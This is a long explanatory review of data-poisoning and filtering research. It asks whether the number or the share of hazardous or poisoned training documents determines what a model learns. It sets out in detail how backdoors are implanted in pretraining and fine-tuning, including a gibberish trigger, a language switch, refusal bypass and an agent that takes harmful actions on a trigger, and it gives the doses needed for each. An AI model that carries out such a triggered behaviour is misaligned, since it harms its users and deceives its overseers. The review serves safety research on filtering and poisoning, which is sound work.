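# Whether the number or the share of surviving hazardous documents determines what a language model learns

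## Counts, shares and why they can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers run the network over an enormous collection of text (the corpus) and adjust its internal numbers (the parameters) to improve its predictions. Much of the text comes from the public web, and a little of it is hazardous, such as material on dangerous pathogens. Some developers therefore filter the corpus before training. Filters miss some hazardous material, so a developer has to decide how much of it to accept.

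A limit on surviving hazardous documents can be set as a number or as a percentage of the corpus. For a corpus of fixed size, the choice makes no difference. It matters when the corpus grows, because 500 documents are a far smaller share of a trillion-token corpus than of a billion-token one, and a percentage limit allows more documents each time the corpus expands. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the number or the share determines what the model learns.

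### How pretraining treats a document

Before training, software splits every document (a web page, a paper, a forum thread) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training then runs in gradient steps. At each step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text from the tokens before it. The training program measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it loads the next batch. One pass through the whole corpus is called an epoch.

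In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering biology text, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a training run of moderate size. Its main pretraining stage covered about 500 billion tokens from 409,935,485 documents, in 119,209 steps of 4,194,304 tokens each. An average document therefore had about 1,220 tokens and supplied roughly 0.03% of the text in its step. The team trained on most documents once, going slightly past one pass when filtering had shrunk the corpus, to keep the total number of training tokens equal. So a typical document makes one small change to the parameters, usually followed by thousands of steps on other subjects.

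### Why filters leave survivors

The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. On a labelled test set, it caught 98.21% of the target documents (its recall), so the remaining 1.79% would have stayed in the corpus. But its precision was low, and only 44.02% of the test documents it flagged were real targets.

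Recall can only be estimated. Measuring it on all 410 million documents would require a correct label for each one, and the filter was needed because those labels didn't exist. O'Brien and colleagues began with labels that came almost entirely from scientific papers, and they worried that a classifier built on these would do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They added rewritten papers and labelled web pages to narrow the gap.

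*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why the gap persists. Good labels cost too much at the scale of a pretraining corpus, so developers use keywords and small classifiers instead. Unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents evidence that models learn effectively from short stretches of text, and a filter that keeps or drops whole documents can remove them only by also discarding a good deal of the benign text around them. Developers can always raise recall by discarding more, but at some point the harm to the model's general ability outweighs the gain.

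### The quantities and how they relate

The rest of the discussion uses these terms.

- The count is the number of documents in the training corpus that carry a given fact or behaviour.
- The share is the number of tokens in those documents divided by all training tokens.
- An exposure is one occasion on which training shows the model a document carrying the fact. Total exposures equal the count times the number of passes.
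- Dilution means adding other data while the number of documents of interest stays fixed.
- Filter recall is the proportion of hazardous documents that a filter removes. A survivor is a hazardous document that it missed.
- Leakage tolerance is the amount of surviving hazardous material that a developer is prepared to accept.

Count and share are linked by a simple identity:

count = share × corpus size ÷ tokens per document

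Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens has 500 pages that mention a harmless fact, the year a small lighthouse opened. If each page is 1,000 tokens long, those pages hold 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the corpus. Multiplying that share by the corpus size and dividing by 1,000 tokens per page gives 500 pages again.

Repetition complicates this slightly. A second pass over the entire corpus doubles the exposures but leaves count and share unchanged. A second pass over one dataset alone doubles the exposures to that dataset and also raises its share of training tokens. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) repeated one dataset more than the rest in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into web text and controlled the mixing ratio r, the share of training tokens drawn from the biographies. With r at 0.1 and 32 billion training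 tokens, the model went through 320,000 biographies about 100 times and through the web text less than once. In a design like this, exposures replace the count in the identity, and total training tokens replace corpus size.

### Two hypotheses

For a fixed model and training procedure, n\* is the number of documents the model needs in order to learn something to a given standard. T is the size of the corpus and L is the length of a document, both in tokens.

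Under the count hypothesis, n\* does not depend on T. Adding clean data leaves learning unchanged.

Under the share hypothesis, n\* = s\* × T ÷ L, where s\* is a fixed share, so the count must grow in proportion to the corpus, and any dilution weakens learning. If a model of a given size does not learn the fact when its share of the corpus is below s\*, then s\* is the threshold frequency for that model size.

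Either the count or the share could plausibly matter. The argument for the count is that each exposure to a fact moves the model's parameters towards it, and text on unrelated subjects doesn't tend to move them back. Consistent with this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to implant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

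One argument for the share is that the loss is an average over tokens. A fact that occupies a minute share of the tokens contributes a minute part of the loss, and a model with limited capacity can lower the average further by storing something else. Gu and colleagues use this to explain why, below a critical mixing ratio, their models memorised almost none of the biographies even after hundreds of exposures to each. The share may also matter because models forget. Five hundred documents spread evenly over the 119,209 steps of the *Deep Ignorance* run would arrive about 240 steps apart. In a corpus ten times larger, with steps of the same size, the gap would be about 2,400 steps, and the model would have more time to forget each document before the next.

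The table takes the lighthouse pages as its starting point: 500 documents and a share of 0.0005%.

| Change | Count | Share | Count hypothesis | Share hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count, corpus ten times larger | 500 | 0.00005% | Same learning | Less learning, as if the original corpus held 50 such pages |
| Fixed share, corpus ten times larger | 5,000 | 0.0005% | More learning, as if the original corpus held 5,000 such pages | Same learning |
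| Larger model, same corpus | 500 | 0.0005% | No change from the data | No change from the data |

In the last row, the number and share of surviving hazardous documents both stay the same, so any difference in learning is an effect of model size. Both hypotheses are compatible with such an effect.

The truth could also lie between the two hypotheses. Suppose n\* grows as T raised to a power α, where α is 0 under the count hypothesis and 1 under the share hypothesis. If α were 0.5, a corpus ten times larger would require about 3.2 times as many documents. Dilution can also work in either direction. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data strengthened an implanted behaviour in some fine-tuning runs (shorter, later training of an existing model) and weakened it in others.

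### Why bigger models muddy the comparison

The obvious way to test the hypotheses is to compare small training runs with large ones, but large runs usually differ from small ones in two respects at once.

Counts and shares can disagree because compute-optimal training uses more text for larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their estimates pair 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, 10 billion with 205.1 billion, and 1 trillion with 21.2 trillion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers often call this "Chinchilla-optimal" training, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test the rule. If developers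 follow the rule and plant the same 500 documents in every corpus, the documents' share falls tenfold each time the model grows tenfold.

Larger models also learn more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a very large model was almost 100 times as sample-efficient as the smallest one. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many passes over its training text each needed to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes and forgot less of what they had memorised as training went on.

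A larger model's faster learning can offset dilution. Let N be the number of parameters, and suppose that the number of documents needed, n\*, grows as T to the power α because of dilution and shrinks as N to the power β because larger models learn faster. Under compute-optimal training T is 20 × N, so n\* varies as N to the power α − β. If both exponents are 0.3, a tenfold larger corpus doubles the number of documents needed and a tenfold larger model halves it. An experimenter would then see the same count succeed at every model size, as the count hypothesis predicts, even though clean data does weaken learning in this example.

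Souly and colleagues recognise the problem. Their main series is compute-optimal, so larger models are trained on more data. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with British partners, explains that at the same percentage of training, every model had been trained on the same expected number of planted documents, but the larger ones had processed far more text. To separate the effects of model size and corpus size, the team also trained its models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of data. For a given model and count, these runs vary only the corpus. This is the right comparison for the question, though each model's corpora differ in size by at most a factor of four.

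According to Souly and colleagues, earlier poisoning work by Zhang and colleagues used the same number of training tokens for models of every size, which shows the effect of model size but does not test the effect of dilution. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes runs at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, so model size and corpus size increase together. The study also tests lower doses on its largest model with the corpus fixed at 100 billion tokens. Because the count and the share then fall together, a weaker effect at a lower dose fits either hypothesis.

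Developers mostly train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal amount, because a small model is cheaper to run once it is finished. If they kept to 20, the confound would matter little in practice, because the gain in sample efficiency from a larger model would offset dilution there too. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of released models, lists about 26 for Nemotron-4 340B and about 96 for Qwen2-72B, both from 2024. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For the smaller one, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the compute-optimal amount. Its corpus grew but the model did not, so no gain in sample efficiency offset the dilution. A result from compute-optimal runs applies to such a model only if dilution has little effect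 by itself.

### What the documents teach

Experiments on this question plant or remove quite different things, and the answer may differ between them.

The simplest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A poisoned document is one that somebody places in training data to implant a chosen behaviour. In a typical experiment, all the poisoned documents teach the same association between trigger and behaviour. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so clean data neither reinforces nor contradicts that association. Dilution should therefore weaken this kind of behaviour the least. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

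A single fact, such as a person's birthplace, is also one association, but it resembles many others. The model has to distinguish it from every other birthplace in the corpus, and all of them draw on the same limited capacity. The test is also stricter, because Gu and colleagues prompted the model with a name and an attribute and accepted only the exact value.

Filtering usually targets a body of connected knowledge, which makes even the count of surviving documents ambiguous. A thousand documents might state one fact a thousand times or a thousand facts once each. Text that the filter rightly keeps can matter too, since general biology may help a model understand a few specialised pages. Researchers measure such knowledge with broad tests. *Deep Ignorance* used multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone scores 25%, and a partial gain on a test like that does not show which facts got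 past the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish precise knowledge, which they think comes from a small subset of documents, from general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. They speculate that filtering works for the knowledge but fails for the tendencies. This possibility is a reason for care in applying poisoning results to filtered corpora. Poisoned documents are uniform and written to teach a model one thing, whereas the documents that survive a filter are varied and were not designed as a set, and a model may learn very little from many of them.

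## Poisoning experiments with a fixed number of documents

In a poisoning experiment, researchers decide exactly how many poisoned documents enter the corpus. This makes poisoning the most direct test of whether the number or the share matters, at least for simple behaviours. Until recently, though, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data as a share of the corpus.

### The dose as a percentage

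Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. For each of the four behaviours they tested, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. After post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, three of the behaviours still had a measurable effect, including a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger, but a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals did not last.

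For the gibberish backdoor, the team also trained models of every size on smaller doses, each a tenth of the last, down to 0.0001%. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens. The number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the results fit either hypothesis.

Whether a dose is expressed as a share or a number matters when extrapolating results to larger corpora. Zhang and colleagues described a dose of 0.1% as 1 billion poisoned tokens per trillion in the corpus, so an attacker would have to poison more tokens as the corpus grows. They defended 0.1% as realistic by citing an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be up to 0.27% of the pretraining data. They also noted that their models had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, and called for more work on how training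 length affects poisoning.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues challenged the assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. They planted at most 500 poisoned documents. Poisoning 0.1% of their largest model's 260-billion-token corpus would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

### Models trained from scratch

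Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size had a compute-optimal corpus, and the two smallest also had corpora half and twice that size, for a total of eight combinations of model and corpus. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

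The team used the gibberish backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues had found most potent, because its effect can be measured during pretraining, without any further training. They had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so fluent text scores low and random text scores high. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

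The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's compute-optimal corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. The table gives the shares for all eight pairings, calculated from that average length.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Share with 100 documents (failed) | Share with 250 documents (worked) |
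|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.00070% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

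A poisoned share of 0.0028% failed in the smallest corpus, while a share about 17 times lower worked in the largest, so no single threshold share fits both results. But the two runs also differ in model size, and a larger model may need fewer poisoned documents.

The course of training suggests that the share of poisoned documents does not by itself determine what a model learns. In Anthropic's compute-optimal runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor latest and most weakly. Its perplexity began to rise about three-quarters of the way through training and ended about 240 above normal. The rise began at about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model and at 55% to 60% in the two largest models, where it reached 400 to 500. If only the share mattered, the smallest model should have learned first, because poisoned documents made up the largest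 share of its corpus. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between models almost disappeared. All four learned the backdoor between about 25% and 55% of the way through training and ended with rises of 355 to 460.

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that greater size may be offsetting a small dampening effect of clean data.

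The results of Zhang and colleagues are a rough independent check. Their gibberish backdoor began to work clearly between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, in a corpus of 100 billion. This range overlaps with the threshold that Souly and colleagues found, which lay between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens in corpora of 6 to 260 billion. The shares match much less well, since 0.001% was enough for Zhang and colleagues but 0.0028% was too little for the smallest model that Souly and colleagues tested. However, the two studies used different documents, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models only after post-training.

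### The same model with more clean data

The runs on half and double the usual data allow comparisons at a fixed model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor in a corpus of 6 billion tokens, while 250 succeeded in a corpus of 24 billion. The successful run had the lower share of poisoned data, 0.0018% against 0.0028%. The same happened at 2 billion parameters, where a share of 0.00084% failed and 0.00053% succeeded. A rule based on share alone would have predicted the opposite in both cases, so the strict share hypothesis is wrong for this backdoor.

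These outcomes do not prove the strict count hypothesis. They show only that the smaller model needed more than 100 documents in the 6-billion-token corpus and no more than 250 in a corpus four times larger, so the number needed could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5. If n\* grows as T to the power α, then α could be anything up to about 0.66.

Anthropic plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents that each model had seen so far. Perplexity rose sharply after about 150 to 250 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and about 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model, in all three corpora. The number did not clearly increase with corpus size for either model, but the ranges are wide enough that a small increase could easily go unnoticed. If the required number grows as corpus size to the power α, with α at 0.2, a corpus four times as large would require only 1.3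 times as many documents. Going from 24 billion tokens to 15 trillion would require 3.6 times as many.

The team did not vary the corpora of the larger models, but runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents can be compared on the same corpus. The run with 250 has twice as much clean text between one poisoned document and the next, an average of about 1 billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the two curves began to climb after nearly the same number of poisoned documents, about 100 to 125. This suggests that the clean text in between did not undo much of the learning, since otherwise the sparser run should have needed noticeably more documents. The evidence is weaker than a change of corpus would provide, because the sparser run was further through training by then, which might also affect how fast a model learns.

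At the two largest model sizes, the failed runs with 100 documents ended at about the point where the curves for the other runs began to rise steeply. So 100 documents may have been only slightly too few for those models.

### Packing poisoned samples into batches

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming the training of an existing model. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family whose developers published copies of each model saved at different stages of training (checkpoints). These experiments used a different backdoor, which was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs in which the model switched.

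Keeping model size fixed, the team trained from the halfway checkpoint for 300 steps and separately varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. The overall poisoning rate ranged fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those trained at lower poisoning rates had processed more clean text by that point. However, the training was short, and the poisoning rates were far higher than in the runs from scratch.

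The number of poisoned samples required did rise when Souly and colleagues put more of them in each batch. They hypothesise that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Doubling the number of similar samples in a batch strengthens the update but is still one step, whereas spreading those samples over two batches gives the model two steps, with the second starting from where the first ended. They leave this for further investigation, but expect the effect to make little difference in realistic cases, where poisoned samples are too sparse to share a batch.

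Another Pythia experiment fits this idea. The team took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned samples, using the same learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The backdoor reached a high success rate in every checkpoint after four batches. The earliest checkpoint had already processed about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the latest about 298 billion, so the additional clean training had not made the backdoor harder to learn.

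A Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so four batches contain about 4,100, roughly 16 times the 250 documents that sufficed when the team scattered them through a corpus. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviours differ, but it is consistent with the hypothesis that a model learns less from each sample when the samples are packed together. It also suggests that steps alone are not the right unit, because four steps on entirely poisoned batches achieved what took a hundred or more scattered documents in the other experiment.

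In a large shuffled corpus, the number of documents is almost the same as the number of training steps that contain one. If 500 documents fell at random among the 119,209 steps of the *Deep Ignorance* run, probably only about one pair would share a step. The two numbers would differ noticeably only if the documents were clustered.

### How fast clean training erodes a backdoor

The effect of dilution depends partly on how fast a model forgets. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with attack success rates near 100% and continued training them on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Success rates fell slowly, and at different speeds depending on how the team had packed the poisoned samples, although all the models had started from nearly the same level. The team compared only three such mixtures, and two of the decay curves crossed, so they did not propose a rule.

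They also trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five poisoned batches, then on clean data for the rest of the original schedule. Its success rate declined roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Slow decay helps explain why the number of poisoned documents predicted success so well. In the 13-billion-parameter model's sparser successful runs, the average gap between poisoned documents was the equivalent of about 500 Pythia steps, and these backdoors lost only part of their strength over that many steps. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be on average 60 billion tokens apart, or nearly 29,000 Pythia steps, but the decay tests covered only a few thousand. The tests also began after the model had fully learned the behaviour, and the weaker effect of a single document might fade at a different rate.

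### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The fine-tuning experiments cover the widest range of clean data because the runs take little compute. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. They kept the model the same, raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and ran each setting five times. The attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Under the share hypothesis, a hundredfold increase in data would have required about a hundred times as many poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

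The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the language-switching version, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest at the largest size, where cost limited most settings to a single run. The clean examples were all questions and answers in English, so they were much less varied than a pretraining corpus.

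In these experiments, the team mixed the poisoned examples evenly with the clean ones. Clean data mattered more when the order changed. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them its success rate was close to zero. When the poisoned examples came last, the model needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for this, but suggests that the clean fine-tuning somehow moves the model into a state from which the behaviour is harder to learn. In the Pythia checkpoints, by contrast, earlier clean training made no difference. A shuffled pretraining corpus more closely resembles the evenly mixed runs.

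The learning rate mattered more than any of the changes in dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90, or 4.5 times as many, at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. The figure of 250 documents comes from one particular behaviour and training procedure, so even if the count hypothesis is correct, the required count may differ for others.

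### How close to constant the number is

The title of the study calls the number "near-constant", and an appendix tries to put a figure on the difference. Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, it found

success rate = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β rises, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate, but a small increase in β makes up for it. Solving the formula for β shows that the number required grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow growth. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the requirement by about 17%. The corresponding formula for Llama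 gives about 11%. In the one for the Pythia experiments, the size of the dataset doesn't appear at all.

The paper warns against relying on the exact formulas. Many functions would fit about equally well over the range studied, and allowing different operations or including different runs could produce another equation. The fits are good evidence that clean data had a small effect within these experiments, but they don't reliably predict what would happen in a corpus a thousand times larger, because formulas that agree over the tested range can diverge far outside it.

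### How far the result extends

The experiments that pretrain models from scratch and separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size stop at 2 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens. The headline result extends to a 13-billion-parameter model with a corpus of 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be nearly 58 times as large as that. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

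The behaviours, writing gibberish and changing language, were also simple, and easy to describe and detect. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers had found it harder to implant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training. The poisoned documents had the same average length in every from-scratch run, so those runs cannot show whether the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens is what stays nearly constant.

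The team also did not put their from-scratch models through realistic post-training. They tried a simplified version on the language-switching models, using German questions with English answers to teach the models not to respond in German. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia similar training brought it almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their gibberish backdoor survived two stages of ordinary post-training. A number of poisoned documents that is sufficient at the end of pretraining may therefore be too small to affect the finished assistant, depending on the behaviour and what the later training covers.

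Later fine-tuning studies support the view that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, determines whether a model learns a backdoor, but the number required varies widely between studies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, and no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The number may be higher because the study taught a 4-billion-parameter model a more complicated behaviour that involved using software tools.

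Some effects of poisoning may follow different rules. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much corrupted text, without a backdoor, harms a model's predictions on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the share of corrupted tokens. But the paper compared models trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of corrupted text rose with its share, and the experiments do not show which caused the damage.

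## Poisoning experiments where the dose or the surrounding data matters

Souly and colleagues taught a model to write gibberish, a very simple behaviour, with 250 poisoned documents. Other researchers have tried to implant harder things, including actions by an AI agent, opinions about companies and false medical claims. In their experiments, more poisoned text often produced a stronger effect, and 250 documents sometimes had no effect. In one set of fine-tuning experiments, researchers also found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective.

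### A harmful action by an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a backdoor meant to make an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands, take a harmful action when its input contains a trigger. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining corpus, then turned each model into an agent with three stages of clean post-training. They gave every agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, let it try each one 32 times, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt included the harmful action. At the highest dose in the table, about 4% of individual attempts included the harmful action, but 20% of requests counted as successes.

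Each result in the table comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same rare trigger. The estimate in the first row is based on the documents' average length of about 200 tokens.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Share | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
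| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |

In the largest model, a tenfold cut in the dose reduced the success rate by a factor of 25, and a further twentyfold cut made no clear difference. The success rate was about 8 in 1,000 requests after the first cut and 14 in 1,000 after the second, and the team attributes the higher rate at the lower dose to noise. A few successes at these doses are probably real, because the same agents never took the action on the same tasks without the trigger.

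The steep drop at the top of the dose series is less certain than it looks, because the series starts from the best of three training runs. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times at 0.1%, changing only the random seed, and success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, with an average of 10.5%.

The three runs with 50,000 documents come closest to a test of count against share, and neither hypothesis fits them. If the count determined learning, all three models should have learned about equally well, or the largest a little better. If the share did, the smallest should have learned best, but it did worst. The middle model may have done best because the smallest had too little capacity and the largest had too diluted a corpus, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. When the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with a share of 0.1%, or about ten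 times as many poisoned documents, three seeds gave only 0.3% to 9.4%. This was worse than the model's result with a smaller count and a smaller share, which neither hypothesis would predict.

The runs do show that 250 documents were not enough for this behaviour. The team tried that number five times, with two kinds of trigger and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and never saw a success. The comparison with the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues is slightly unfair, because these documents were much shorter: 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, and success in four runs at that dose was still between 0% and 1.4%. The agents also had to keep the behaviour through post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not require of their gibberish backdoor.

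With the dose held at 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of 100 billion, success still depended heavily on other factors. Switching to a second trigger, an ordinary string that a user's own request might contain, raised average success in the largest model from 10.5% to 92.7%. Success with that trigger was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion, so larger models learned or kept the backdoor better when the count and share were both the same. A different set of poisoned documents, teaching the same action with the same trigger, produced only 3.2% success in the largest model.

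### An opinion without a trigger

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, implanted an opinion that a model might express in any conversation. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the compute-optimal amount. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to an otherwise identical statement favouring its competitor. Models trained without the poisoned text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

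The table shows the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies. The first number in each cell was measured at the end of pretraining, and the second after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Share 0.001% | Share 0.01% | Share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 / 1.8 | 9.5 / 5.5 | 18.6 / 7.4 |
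| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 / 3.1 | 16.0 / 5.3 | 20.1 / 5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 / 4.2 | 15.1 / 2.9 | 19.6 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 2.7 | 20.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 / 2.3 | 18.7 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 2.6 |

At the end of pretraining, the dose clearly mattered until the effect levelled off at about 20 points. The share alone describes the results poorly, because at 0.001% the shift was almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. The corpus grew with the model, so the same share gave the smallest model 26,000 poisoned tokens and the biggest 520,000.

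The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in opinion better than their share does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens, and their opinions shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differed tenfold. At about 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The shifts were less similar in the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001%. Both were trained on between 520,000 and 600,000 poisoned tokens, but the smaller model shifted by 16.0 points and the larger by only 11.2, as one would expect if clean text weakened the effect.

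The larger model in each pair has about ten times as many parameters, so model size also confounds these comparisons. The comparisons also measure the effect of the number of exposures more than the number of documents. Graf and colleagues drew the poisoned text for each pair of companies from only 40 short passages, so even 26,000 tokens of it must contain many repeats.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In those two, a hundredfold increase in the dose made no consistent difference after tuning. After post-training, the agent backdoor showed the opposite trend and succeeded more often in larger models. One possible reason is that an opinion without a trigger can appear in ordinary conversations, so clean training acts on it directly, but clean conversations rarely contain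 a backdoor's trigger. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### False medical claims

Medical misinformation is closer to hazardous knowledge because it consists of claims about the world and needs no trigger. Alber and colleagues at New York University studied it in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that misinformation in as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

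The team worked with the Pile, a widely used training corpus. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with false articles. The resulting models gave more harmful answers in that field and on medical subjects the team had not targeted. When the team then lowered the dose to 0.001%, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information.

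That percentage includes any mistakes that a clean model would also have made, so the increase is a better guide. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper as finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in the form of 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This is a modest effect from eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

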